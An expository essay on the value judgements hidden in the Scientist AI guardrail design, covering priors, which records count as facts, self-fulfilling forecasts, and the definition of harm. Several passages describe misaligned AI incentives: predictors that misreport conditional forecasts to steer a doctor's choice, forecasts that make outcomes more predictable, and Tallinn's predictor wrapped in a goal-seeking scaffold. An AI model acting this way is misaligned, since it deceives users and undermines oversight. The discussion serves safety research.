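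Consequence invariance, too, gives "neutrality only up to the evenness of the prior", and the example of the counter shows why that condition matters. Any published forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true, so if the predictor announces a 70% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 70%. The proof that the predictor cannot steer the counter to +5 assumes a prior that treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely.

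Suppose the developers chose a different prior, one that assigned probability 1 to the system publishing a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the counter is below +5 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. These forecasts would be exactly right, so they would match the posterior. They would also pass the test for consequence invariance, because the posterior always passes it, but they would still push the counter towards +5. Bengio and colleagues note in a footnote that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies has to depend on the prior in this way.

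Developers are unlikely to choose such a strange prior by accident. But the example shows that someone has to inspect the prior, because a proof that training does not favour any outcome does not rule out a preference already in the prior.

### Which records enter as facts

In the design of Scientist AI, most records are reports of what people said, and someone has to write the rules that separate these from facts. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, nevertheless described the system as working "purely on the basis of facts" when Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero in September 2026 (LawZero, 2026).

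The label matters because the Predictor treats a fact as certain. For example, the earlier calculation for compound C treated "8 of 10 liver-cell cultures died" as a fact and gave 0.70. But the developers probably did not watch the cultures die. They may have read about the deaths in a journal, so they could instead record that a laboratory reported them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the laboratory made up its results, and that half of invented reports would look like this one whichever theory is true. The records are then about 6 times as probable under the liver theory, instead of 12, and the probability that compound C is toxic falls from 0.70 to 0.59.

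Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as one of their examples of a fact. It is a theory that astronomers accept because the evidence is overwhelming, not a measurement or a proof. Bengio and colleagues also say that designers may give some scientific statements a factual meaning. Designers who do this have to decide how much evidence is enough, so they are accepting a hypothesis in Rudner's sense. After that, no later record can lower the hypothesis's probability unless someone changes its label.

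Almost nobody would object to treating the Earth's orbit as a fact. But designers might apply a different standard depending on a record's conclusion. If they entered findings of toxicity as facts but findings of safety as claims, they would bias the Predictor towards caution, just as the double-weighted classifier did. They can avoid this by setting the same standard for both before they look at the results. Bengio and colleagues still expect some sorting errors, and they recommend checks on data quality and more abstention where safety is at stake.

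Choosing which records to collect could introduce a similar bias. If journals publish studies that find a danger more readily than studies that find none, even correctly labelled records will make chemicals look more dangerous than they are. The 2026 paper allows for this by including variables that represent which records enter the dataset. The Predictor could then learn that journals favour alarming results and correct for it, if the data contain enough evidence of what the journals leave out.

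### A disputed official statistic

Defining an official statistic can involve a value judgement even when nobody disputes the counts. Under the usual international definition, unemployed people have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. In a hypothetical country, 950,000 people have jobs, 50,000 are looking for one, and 40,000 want a job but have given up looking. The statistics office leaves out the last group and reports unemployment of 5%, while a trade union includes them and reports 8.7%.

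Two economists could accept all three counts and still disagree about whether the 40,000 are unemployed. One might want to include them because she thinks the government owes them help, which is a value judgement. The other might prefer the narrow rate because it predicts wage growth better, a reason others can test.

If the designers entered "unemployment was 5%" as a fact, they would adopt the office's definition for every user. They can instead record that the office stated 5% and the union stated 8.7%. Both records are true, and neither commits the Predictor to a definition.

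The definition becomes a problem again when a user asks whether unemployment was above 8%. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to represent ambiguous wording as uncertainty. If it gave the union's meaning a weight of 20%, it would return a probability of about 0.20, although nobody is uncertain about how many people lack jobs. The weight would depend on how the sources use the word, so an office that published far more than the union could shift the answer towards its own definition. A user can avoid the problem by asking whether more than 8% of the people who have or want a job are without one. The Predictor should then return a probability near 1.

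Spelling out the question works only if someone has collected the relevant data. If the office never asked people who had stopped looking for work whether they still wanted a job, contextualization could not recover the missing 40,000. Officials would have decided what to ask long before any AI developer saw the data.

### What the system can say about right and wrong

Moral statements are harder to handle because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false at all. In metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, some philosophers think "torture is wrong" states a truth, while others think it expresses an attitude, like booing.

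Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that contextualization has to take a side in this dispute. They reply that the system records only that a particular person said "torture is wrong", and everyone agrees that such a report is either true or false. The system handles "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" the same way.

This reply works for the training records, but it does not settle how the system should respond when a user asks whether torture is wrong. The Explainer's possible explanations for an ordinary claim must include that the claim is true. For example, the manufacturer may have called compound C safe because it is safe. If the designers apply this rule to "torture is wrong", the Predictor must give the statement a probability, which assumes that it can be true. If they treat it as a preference, like the remark about red, the Predictor has no probability to estimate. Bengio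 and colleagues leave this choice open.

Even if the Predictor gave a probability, it is unclear what evidence could support it. Dead cell cultures are evidence of toxicity, but no instrument measures wrongness. People's upbringing, sympathy and laws might fully explain why they condemn torture, and would produce the same records of condemnation whether or not torture is wrong. Those records would then leave the prior unchanged, as in the power grid case. Some philosophers would reply that moral truths help explain what people believe, but the two sides could read the same records and still disagree.

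Bengio and colleagues admit that Scientist AI, like human scientists, "has no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". They limit their claims about accuracy to statements that are definitely true or false.

The Predictor could still answer many questions that matter to a moral decision. Suppose a hospital is considering giving compound C to dying patients without telling them. The Predictor could check the plan against a stated moral principle and predict how many patients the compound would poison, whether the plan would break the law and how many doctors would condemn it. But none of these answers would establish that the plan is wrong. Nor would wide approval establish that it is right, since an accurate report of European opinion in 1700 would have shown wide acceptance of slavery.

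The hospital would also have to word its questions carefully, because many ordinary words combine a description with a moral judgement. If it asked whether the plan would "exploit" the patients, two people who agreed about everything that would happen to the patients could still give different answers.

### Whether people can test these choices

A defender of Scientist AI could reply that scientists make choices like these all the time, as when statisticians choose priors and laboratories decide which measurements to trust. Such choices are not necessarily value judgements, and other people can criticize them and test what follows from them.

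Bengio and colleagues propose several such tests. Developers could check whether the Predictor distinguishes a claim from a report that someone made it, and whether its answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased or translated. If it returned 0.70 for compound C in English and 0.45 in French, they would know something had gone wrong. They could also inspect the Explainer's statements to see whether it explains what people say by facts about the world or only by what other people have said. Developers could extend these tests to the prior by writing the theories in a different description language, retraining a small Predictor and seeing which answers change.

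This is a good reply for questions like how toxic compound C is. People with very different values can agree on what makes an answer accurate, and further studies will correct a poor choice of language. It doesn't help a user who wants to know whether torture is wrong, because people don't agree on how to score the answers.

For the power grid, retraining would show that the answer depends on the language, but nobody could tell which language had done better until an attack on that scale happened. Engineers could look for indirect evidence by testing which language would have given better warnings of past banking crises and epidemics, which also spread from small beginnings. They would then have to argue about how closely a power grid resembles a banking system. Evidence could help settle this, but they might have to decide whether to block an action before then.

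## Which questions are asked, and which of several accurate answers is given

Even a Predictor with a good prior and sound records answers only the questions that people or software ask it. Someone also has to decide which of its answers a user sees. In some cases, either of two different forecasts would prove accurate if the system published it, because people's reactions would make it come true.

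### One policy question, two accurate answers

Suppose a health ministry has a fixed budget for preventing deaths from liver cancer. It could screen adults for tumours or vaccinate infants against hepatitis B, a virus that can cause liver cancer decades after infection. The Predictor accurately answers that screening is likely to prevent more deaths over the next 10 years, but that vaccination is likely to prevent more over the next 40. The ministry's decision could therefore depend on which period its officials ask about.

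The table gives invented figures for the number of deaths each programme would prevent. It includes a third option, antiviral drugs for people who already carry the virus, which neither official asked about.

| Programme | Deaths prevented in 10 years | Deaths prevented in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Screening adults | 300 | 900 |
| Vaccinating infants | 10 | 3,000 |
| Treating carriers | 280 | 2,700 |

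Let w be the weight that an official gives to preventing a death after year 10, compared with one before then. Screening is worth 300 + 600w to her, and vaccination is worth 10 + 2,990w. She should prefer vaccination if w is above about 0.12. Two officials who accept every figure in the table can still disagree about w, so choosing a time horizon is a value judgement. The chance of discovering a cure by 2050 is no reason to choose a low w, because the forecasts should already allow for it.

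The third option matters even more than the horizon. Treating carriers is worth 280 + 2,420w, so it is the best choice for any w between about 0.01 and 0.47. Officials who compared only screening and vaccination might argue for months about how to weigh present deaths against future ones, although many would have agreed on treating carriers if someone had asked about it.

A defender of goal-free AI could reply that the ministry should ask more questions. Each one takes little effort, so officials could request forecasts for several horizons and show the minister where the ranking changes. This is good advice, and it would make the choice of horizon explicit. The minister would still have to choose w, and somebody would have to think of treating carriers. Software could generate further options, but its designers would have to decide what it should look for. If it searched only for ways to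 prevent deaths, its list would not include spending the money on pain relief.

### Who decides what gets studied

The ministry gets a useful answer only if someone has already studied the disease. The choice of research problem affects which questions a Predictor can answer well, even if, as Rudner's opponents could say, that choice comes before the science begins.

Funders' interests influence that choice. Drug companies have long invested little in diseases that mainly affect poor people, such as sleeping sickness, because the patients cannot pay high prices. A Predictor trained on the resulting records would have much more evidence about a drug for high cholesterol than about one for sleeping sickness. Its answer about the sleeping sickness drug might stay close to the prior, as it did for the power grid. That answer would be honest, but a cautious official might then fund the cholesterol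 drug because its benefits were more certain, and so repeat the priorities of earlier funders.

Comparing research spending with the harm each disease does gives only rough evidence of such a bias. If one disease kills ten times as many people as another but receives the same research funding, the funders may care less about its victims. But scientists may also have fewer promising ideas about it, or they may already have a cheap treatment that health services fail to deliver. A fairer comparison would use an estimate of how many deaths another million dollars of research on each disease would prevent. The Predictor could help to produce that estimate, though funders would still have to decide whether preventing deaths was the right aim.

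The Predictor could also help choose the next study by estimating which experiment would most reduce uncertainty. The person asking would have to say which uncertainty to reduce. Developers make a related choice when they decide how much weight to give each question in training.

### Goals in a series of questions

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a more dangerous way for a goal to enter through questions. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell, imagined a program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported research on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that someone could connect this program to a simple "master" program with a measurable goal. In his example, the master program would repeatedly query the predictor for data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere,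 then send the data. The two programs together would be an agent with a terrible goal, even if every prediction were accurate.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and their safety argument does not cover agentic scaffolds built around the Predictor. If software writes the questions and acts on the answers, its designers have to give it a goal and so face the original value specification problem. A person who writes the questions can stop when an answer looks wrong. Tallinn pointed out that this person could still do great damage by acting on the answer to an ambiguous question. Karnofsky worried more that someone would deliberately use such a program to gain power.

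### What a tool shows its user

A year later, Karnofsky developed this idea into a proposal for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The essay criticized a nonprofit that wanted to work out how to give a powerful AI a goal good for humanity. Karnofsky thought even the best team would probably fail at this, and pointed to Google Maps as a safer model. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

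Karnofsky described a tool as software instructed to calculate which action would maximize some parameter P and then "summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner". An agent would carry out the action instead. He argued that a tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but would have no reason to trick anyone.

The user of such a tool still has to choose P. This is less dangerous than giving P to an agent, because she can look at the proposed action and reject it. Her protection therefore depends on the tool's summary, and Karnofsky's essay did not explain how the software should select what to include in it.

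Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit, replied that when a chess program recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a search through billions of positions, which no player could read. He suggested that a programmer trying to define "describe the consequences" precisely might have to write something like "make the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences more accurate". Accuracy does not determine which consequences are relevant. A program following this instruction would also choose its words for their effect on the user's mind, so it would have a goal.

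Their exchange was mainly about explaining plans, but summarizing a forecast raises the same difficulty. A forecast of 300 yes-or-no events has 2^300 possible outcomes, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Reporting each event separately would shorten the list to 300 probabilities, but a real policy affects far more than 300 things. Google Maps avoids the problem because its designers decided in advance that travellers care about a few things, such as time and distance, though someone walking home at night might care more about street lighting.

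Unlike Karnofsky's tool, Scientist AI never has to summarize the future, because its Predictor returns a probability for one statement at a time. Whoever writes the statements therefore decides what the user learns. An official who asks only how a screening programme would affect deaths from liver cancer will get an accurate answer, but will not learn whether the programme would also put 20,000 healthy people through a painful biopsy.

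The Explainer might not mention the biopsies either. If they hardly affect the number of deaths, they do little to explain the answer, even if the patients would mind them a lot.

The scaffold could look for such side effects by asking the Predictor what the minister would want to know. The Predictor can use records of what she has said and done to estimate the probability that she would consider 20,000 needless biopsies important. This is a promising answer to the selection problem because designers would not need to write down everything people care about, but they would still have to decide whose concerns count. The minister might mainly want to know how the programme would affect her re-election, while the patients would want to know about the biopsies.

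The designers would also need a rule for ranking the facts. Suppose the scaffold can show five of the 1,000 effects it has checked and picks those most likely to change the minister's decision. One child's death in her constituency might then displace 50 deaths elsewhere, because she would react to it more strongly. If the scaffold instead picked the effects she would consider most important after a week of careful thought, the 50 deaths might come first. The Predictor could estimate both reactions, but the designers would have to choose between the two rules.

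Karnofsky's point about trickery still matters. A user who gets an incomplete answer from an honest system can ask another question, and the system has no motive to hide the biopsies. But she has to suspect that something is missing. Standard checklists would help, much as regulators require drug companies to report side effects as well as benefits. People can add to a checklist when they discover an omission.

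### Forecasts that make themselves true

Choosing what to report becomes harder when the report affects the event. Suppose a system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which so many savers withdraw their money that the bank fails. If the published probability is above one half, savers panic and a run happens with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the probability of a run is 0.05. The only accurate numbers the system could publish are 0.9 and 0.05. If it published 0.30, for example, the true probability would be 0.05.

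Bengio and colleagues call a published value q consistent if

q = Q(run | the system publishes q)

where Q is the Predictor's probability. Both 0.9 and 0.05 satisfy this equation. The Bayesian posterior is still unique, because "How likely is a run if the system publishes 0.9?" has one correct answer, and so does the same question about 0.05. The equation leaves open which of the two numbers the system should publish.

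Asking "Will there be a run?" does not settle which accurate forecast is given, because the answer depends on what the system will publish. If the Predictor treated 0.9 and 0.05 as equally likely to be published, it would return their average, 0.475. Publishing 0.475 would reassure savers and reduce the true probability of a run to 0.05.

Developers could try rewarding whichever forecast scores better once the result is known. Under log loss, the average penalty is about 0.33 for publishing 0.9 and 0.20 for publishing 0.05, so this reward would favour the calm outcome, but only because of these particular probabilities. If savers who saw a warning ran with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, the average penalty for publishing 0.99 would be only 0.06, and the reward would favour the forecast that destroys the bank. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains that standard scoring rules give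 better expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict, so they encourage a forecaster to make the world more predictable.

Consequence-invariant training removes this reward. Its formal definition treats two self-fulfilling answers with the same prior probability as interchangeable, so training cannot favour either, and something outside the Predictor has to choose between them.

### How the scaffold chooses

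In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses among accurate answers using explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow several criteria, including how well a forecast satisfies the consistency equation and how likely it is to lead to the harmful event. For the bank, both 0.9 and 0.05 satisfy the equation exactly, so the scaffold needs another criterion to choose between them. If the designers' definition of the harmful event includes bank failures, the scaffold can choose 0.05 because it makes a run less likely. Almost everyone would accept this choice, and it would not deceive savers, since the number is correct once the system publishes it.

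An election is a harder case. Suppose undecided voters like to back a winner, so candidate A will win with probability 0.7 if the published forecast gives her more than an even chance, 0.3 if it gives her an even chance or less, and 0.55 if the system publishes nothing. A forecast of either 0.7 or 0.3 would be accurate. The designers have defined the harmful event as mass violence and do not count either candidate's victory as harm.

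The rule of preferring the forecast with less predicted harm might still determine which forecast is published. If the Predictor put the chance of mass violence at 0.0010 after publishing 0.7 and 0.0011 after publishing 0.3, the scaffold would publish 0.7. A difference of one in ten thousand, which could easily be an error, would decide which candidate gained a 40-percentage-point advantage. The designers could program the scaffold to ignore such small differences, but then they would need another criterion for choosing between the forecasts.

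Several criteria sound neutral but lead to different results. The scaffold could pick the accurate forecast closest to what would happen if it stayed silent, which would mean publishing 0.7 and helping candidate A. It could toss a coin, which would give her an average chance of 0.5 and slightly help her opponent. It could also withhold the forecast and leave her chance at 0.55. Withholding it would deprive voters of information that some of them would use to vote tactically, even though silence seems the least intrusive option. Countries differ on whether to ban the publication of polls just before an election, and a better forecast would not settle that disagreement. The guardrail withholds an answer only when releasing it adds enough predicted harm, so the designers would have to add a separate rule for elections.

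Auditing makes such a rule visible, so voters could object to a scaffold that always favoured one party, but the designers still have to decide which rule to write.

### When every published number is wrong

In some situations, no forecast would be accurate once published. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the system publishes 90%, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20%, but if it publishes 20%, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%.

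For such cases, Bengio and colleagues say that the scaffold can choose a forecast that comes close to satisfying the consistency equation. The closest forecast is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, and the true risk is 90%, 20 percentage points above the forecast. A forecast of 71% would get the patient extra care and lower the true risk to 20%, which would save most of these patients. But a scaffold that picked the smallest error would choose 70%, the forecast that causes the most deaths, because 71% would be off by 51 points.

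The guardrail might not catch this, because it compares the danger of publishing 70% with the danger of publishing nothing. If patients without a forecast also get no extra care, the two dangers are equal. A scaffold designed to reduce predicted harm would publish 71% or more, but its own predictions would show that number to be far from the truth. Asking a different question is a better solution.

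### Remedies and what they leave open

An AI can instead be asked to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on oracle AI, proposed a counterfactual oracle that does this. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the trainers score the oracle only on those occasions. An erased answer cannot influence events, so manipulating readers cannot improve the oracle's score. This argument about incentives assumes that training gives the oracle the intended aim.

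For the intensive care patient, the counterfactual answer is 90%. This is useful to a doctor who understands that it describes what would happen without extra care, but it doesn't show how much the extra care would help. For the election, the answer is 0.55, which would stop being true if the system published it, because voters would then raise candidate A's chance to 0.7. The person asking has to decide whether she needs a forecast of what would happen if no forecast were published. Scientist AI can answer such questions without erasing anything, because its designers train the Predictor to estimate what would happen if the scaffold released no prediction.

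Conditional predictions give a separate forecast for each action the user could take. The doctor would learn that the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and neither figure depends on how she reacts to the forecast. But this creates a new incentive for a predictor optimized for its score, because nobody can check its forecast for an action the user doesn't take.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to a choice between two treatments. Suppose the first cures 50% of patients and the second cures 25%. If the predictor reports both figures accurately, the doctor chooses the first treatment, and the predictor's average log loss is 0.69. If it instead reports that the first cures only 20%, she chooses the second, which halves the patient's chance of a cure. The predictor's average loss falls to 0.56, and no one discovers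 the false report.

Othman and Sandholm proved that none of the usual symmetric scoring rules can fix this for a single predictor if the doctor always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to say which outcomes they prefer. Hudson notes two ways around the result. The doctor could sometimes choose treatments at random, but she would have to be willing to use terrible ones occasionally. Or she could reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, but then she would have to specify her values, which goal-free AI was supposed to avoid.

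Hudson's solution uses two predictors in a zero-sum competition, where each one's score is its accuracy minus the other's. If both are equally accurate, each scores zero whichever treatment the doctor chooses, so neither gains by steering her towards a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict. When they disagree about a treatment, she uses the more favourable forecast. If one predictor claimed that the first treatment cured only 20%, the honest one would still report 50%, and she would choose that treatment. The dishonest predictor's average loss would be 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the honest one, so lying would lower its score by 0.22.

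Hudson proved that when two or more predictors know the true probabilities and are scored by a zero-sum rule, every equilibrium leads the user to the action she would choose if she knew the probabilities too. In an equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. The predictors have a positive incentive to be honest about the action she takes, but for other actions they merely have no reason to lie under the basic scheme. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

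In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained some models on an ordinary accuracy score that also rewarded them for influencing the user's choice. These models became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but much worse at predicting the outcomes of the alternatives, and the user's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving. In another experiment, with models that had already learned to steer the user's choice, removing the reward for steering reduced it, but a version of zero-sum training that compared two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced it faster and further.

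The second result is relevant to Scientist AI because removing the reward resembles training only on past records. It suggests that such training may not fully remove a model's existing tendency to steer, although the experiment was tiny and Scientist AI is meant never to acquire that tendency. Hudson also warns that steering could arise without such a reward in training, for example through economic competition. If hospitals kept buying whichever forecasting system had the best record after release, they would be selecting for systems that made patients more predictable. The 2026 rules stop developers from choosing between versions of the Predictor in this way, but they cover only training, so they do not stop customers from doing the same.

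Even if conditional predictions are perfectly honest, the user still has to list the actions to ask about. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could then influence his order by saying that he won't enjoy his meal, which might lead him to choose something cheap. More detailed options leave less room for this, and the user can search a long list quickly. She splits the options in half, asks what would happen if she eventually chose from each half, and repeats this with the better half. A million options would take about 20 steps, but the search can only find the option she needs if it is on the list.

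She also has to know which outcome she prefers. The doctor does, since she wants her patient to live. In the election example, the honest conditional forecasts give candidate A a 70% chance of winning if the published forecast is 0.7, 30% if it is 0.3 and 55% if nothing is published. Zero-sum training would help a publisher get these figures right. If he supported candidate A, he could then publish 0.7, and his forecast would be accurate.

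## What counts as harm

The guardrail would not stop a publisher from using an accurate forecast to help candidate A, because the designers in that example did not count either candidate's victory as harm. It checks only for the harmful event, H, which in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design is a statement that turns out to be true or false. They leave the choice of H to people and do not settle whether the designers will choose well, which they call "an important and very difficult normative question".

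### Choosing the event

Suppose a farming cooperative asks whether a new insecticide would protect its rice. The accurate answer is yes, and if the system gives that answer, farmers across the region will start spraying. The table lists five events the designers might have chosen as H, with invented probabilities.

| Possible harmful event | Probability if the system answers | Probability if it stays silent |
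|---|---|---|
| Insecticides poison at least 10 people within 5 years | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Insecticides poison at least 10 people within 40 years | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Farm workers suffer at least twice their neighbours' rate of poisoning | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| At least a million fish die within 5 years | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| At least 10 people starve within 5 years | 0.02 | 0.20 |

If the guardrail withholds any answer that adds 5 percentage points of risk, it releases this one under the first and last definitions and withholds it under the other three. Two designers could accept every number in the table and still choose different rows. One might think the death of a fish matters only if somebody wanted to eat it. The other might accept a risk that the whole region shares but object to one that falls mainly on farm workers. They could also disagree about how much a poisoning 30 years from now matters today,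 as the officials did about deaths from liver cancer.

The last row concerns a lost benefit, since people starve if the farmers never learn about the insecticide. The guardrail's formula counts increases in the probability of H but treats decreases as zero. If H is starvation, the answer passes, but the lives it saves don't offset the risk in a separate check for poisoning. The designers could combine both harms in one event, "at least 10 people starve within 5 years or insecticides poison at least 10 within 40". If starvation and poisoning are independent, answering would then add about 10 percentage points of risk instead of 28. The guardrail would still withhold the answer, but by a much smaller margin.

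Bengio and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Their measure is based on the assumption that silence is the cautious option and that nothing happens by default when the system withholds an answer, but they say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

Because H is either true or false, the designers also have to decide how large a harm must be before it counts. With a cut-off of 10 poisonings, 9 do not count as harm, and 10,000 count the same as 10. The designers could add a second check for larger disasters with a stricter limit, but they would have to choose a cut-off for that check too.

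Any definition of harm needs a cut-off, as the example of offence shows. Suppose a million people read an answer and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it offensive. If their reactions are independent, the chance that at least one takes offence is above 99.99%. A guardrail that counted one offended reader as harm would therefore block nearly everything that reached a large audience. The designers would have to say how many people must take offence, and how badly.

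A broad definition of harm also weakens the protection the safety theorem offers, because Bengio and colleagues apply it only to harms that would take many coordinated errors or very large ones. The harm in their mental-health illustration took 10,000 errors. Offending a reader might take only one, and at the illustration's error rate, one network in a hundred would make it. The theorem would still be true, but R, the share of dangerous networks, would no longer be tiny. Designers who want strong protection from the theorem therefore have a technical reason to leave small harms out of H, even if they think those harms matter.

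The harms used as examples in the 2026 paper are all large, but defining them still requires judgement. In one example, H is the event that the system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. In another, H is a concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified level. That actor could be a company whose customers prefer its products. An economist who worries about monopoly might set the level low, while one who thinks successful companies deserve their market share might set it high or drop the event.

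### Compared with what

The guardrail compares what happens if the system answers with what happens if it stays silent. Philosophers have had little success finding a more general definition of harm. Ben Bradley tried, and concluded that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent ones.

The most widely accepted definition is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They compare a person's actual wellbeing with what it would have been under a default action, such as giving a placebo, and they count only the losses:

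harm = average of max(0, wellbeing under the default − actual wellbeing)

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but half of those killed by the second would have recovered without it. Its expected harm is therefore 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. The researchers say that doctors consistently prefer the first treatment.

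A guardrail with "the patient dies" as its harmful event would pass both treatments, because each lowers the probability of death from 0.5 to 0.2. The designers could instead define H as "the treatment kills a patient who would have lived without it". The Predictor would then have to identify which patients would have recovered without treatment. Survival rates alone cannot show this, but a model of how the disease and the drug work might.

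This definition of harm does not determine how much benefit would justify a harm. Suppose chemists improve the second treatment so that it cures 90% of patients and kills 10%. It now saves more people than the first, with an expected harm of 0.05. Richens and colleagues allow for an aversion to harm by subtracting λ times the harm from the overall outcome, but a clinical trial could not establish what λ should be. The improved treatment scores 0.90 − 0.05λ against 0.80 for the first, so a doctor should reject it if her λ is above 2.

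In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead define harm in terms of causation. In their account, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below a default level of wellbeing, which people may set differently in different situations. In one of their examples, rebels in one camp are about to launch an attack that will kill all the refugees in another. An armed drone's software cannot tell which camp is which, and the drone bombs the refugees' camp.

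If the default is to do nothing, the basic formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero, because the rebels would have killed the refugees anyway. Beckers and colleagues think the drone clearly harmed the refugees. Their test for causation lets them remove the bombs while holding fixed the fact that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would then have lived, so the bombs caused their deaths. This conflict is with the basic formula. Richens and colleagues also offer a more elaborate measure for complicated cases, and they argue that a careful causal analysis can deal with the usual counterexamples to the comparative definition.

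The wording of H determines which view the guardrail follows. Suppose the drone's target is equally likely to be either camp. If H is "the refugees die", bombing lowers the probability of H from 1 to 0.5, because a hit on the rebels would save the refugees, so the guardrail allows the bombing. If H is "our bombs kill refugees", bombing raises the probability of H from 0 to 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the bombing, even though it is the refugees' only chance of survival. People who agree on all these probabilities could still disagree about which event matters.

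The same choice arises when a system only answers questions. Suppose a user asks for a poison recipe that he could find on another website within an hour. Refusing would hardly change the chance of a murder, so a guardrail that compares the outcomes of answering and refusing might let the recipe through. A designer who thinks it is wrong to supply a murderer, even if he could get the recipe elsewhere, would want H to mention who supplied it.

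The causal account also leaves people to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds but must give its driver 10 seconds' warning before he takes over. It steers into a safety fence and injures him. He is worse off than if he had finished his journey unhurt, but better off than if the car had carried on. In another example, a patient dies because a hospital's diagnostic system overlooked a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. Her family compares the outcome with what a doctor would have done. The hospital replies that the system makes fewer mistakes overall and that using it was the best policy.

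They see this flexibility as an advantage of their definition. When people disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, the disagreement can be treated as one about the right default, which makes its source easier to find. But whoever writes a guardrail for the hospital still has to pick a default or leave the wording vague.

### Keeping several readings in play

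The Scientist AI design does allow some vagueness. H would be stated in ordinary language, and the Predictor would use several readings of it, each with its own weight. This avoids a weakness of the ministry's agent, which could cause a disaster by following one literal reading of its instructions.

Suppose the designers define H as "the answer seriously harms someone", and a newspaper asks the system how likely it is that a mayor has early dementia. The definition can be read in at least three ways. The first counts only death or bodily injury, the second adds mental illness, and the third also adds the loss of a reputation or a career. The table gives invented weights for these readings and the probability of harm under each if the system answers. If it doesn't answer, the probability of harm is almost zero on every reading.

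| Reading of "seriously harms" | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| The above, or mental illness | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The above, or loss of reputation or career | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.033

If the limit is 0.05, a guardrail that uses the average releases the answer, while one that uses the 0.6 from the worst reading withholds it.

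Bengio and colleagues described both rules in 2025. In one passage, they proposed estimating the average probability of harm across all plausible readings. In another, they proposed a warning if harm is plausible under "any reasonable interpretation" of the safety goals. Their step-by-step description of the guardrail contains a third rule, estimating the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading. For the mayor, this also gives 0.6, because anything that counts as harm on the first two readings also counts on the third. The third rule can be stricter than the worst-reading rule when the readings cover different things. Suppose only injuries count as harm on one reading and only financial losses on another. If each has a probability of 0.04 and the two never happen together, the chance of violating at least one reading is 0.08, so the answer would fail this test but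 pass the other two.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues had the guardrail request a single probability of H from the Predictor, which amounts to averaging over the readings of H. They argue that a dangerous reading will raise this probability by itself. In the mayor's case, the third reading does raise the average, which would be about 0.003 without it, but not enough to block the answer.

The average depends heavily on the weights. If weight moved from the first reading to the third, the guardrail would start to withhold the answer once the third reading's weight passed about 0.08. Part of this weight could represent ordinary uncertainty about what the designers meant, which they can reduce by explaining, for example, that they had a mayor's career in mind. But if the weight reflects how often people use "harm" in each sense, averaging turns a moral disagreement into a 5% chance that wrecking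 a career is a serious harm, even though people who believe it is one don't think the chance is that small.

The worst-reading rule protects a minority view better, but somebody has to decide which readings are plausible enough to include. If the designers ignore readings with a weight below 0.10, the third reading drops out, the highest remaining probability of harm is 0.01, and the guardrail releases the answer. If they include every reading anyone could defend, the guardrail might block a favorable restaurant review because it harms the restaurant next door.

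The choice of rule is also a value judgement. Two editors could accept every number in the mayor's table and still disagree about the rule. One could prefer averaging because voters need to know about their mayor's health, while the other could prefer the worst reading because a false rumour could ruin her.

### What a cautious guardrail can guarantee

Averaging can also go wrong when the uncertainty is about facts. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagined a committee of wise people with different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, the others can outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest estimate, the true probability of harm cannot exceed it.

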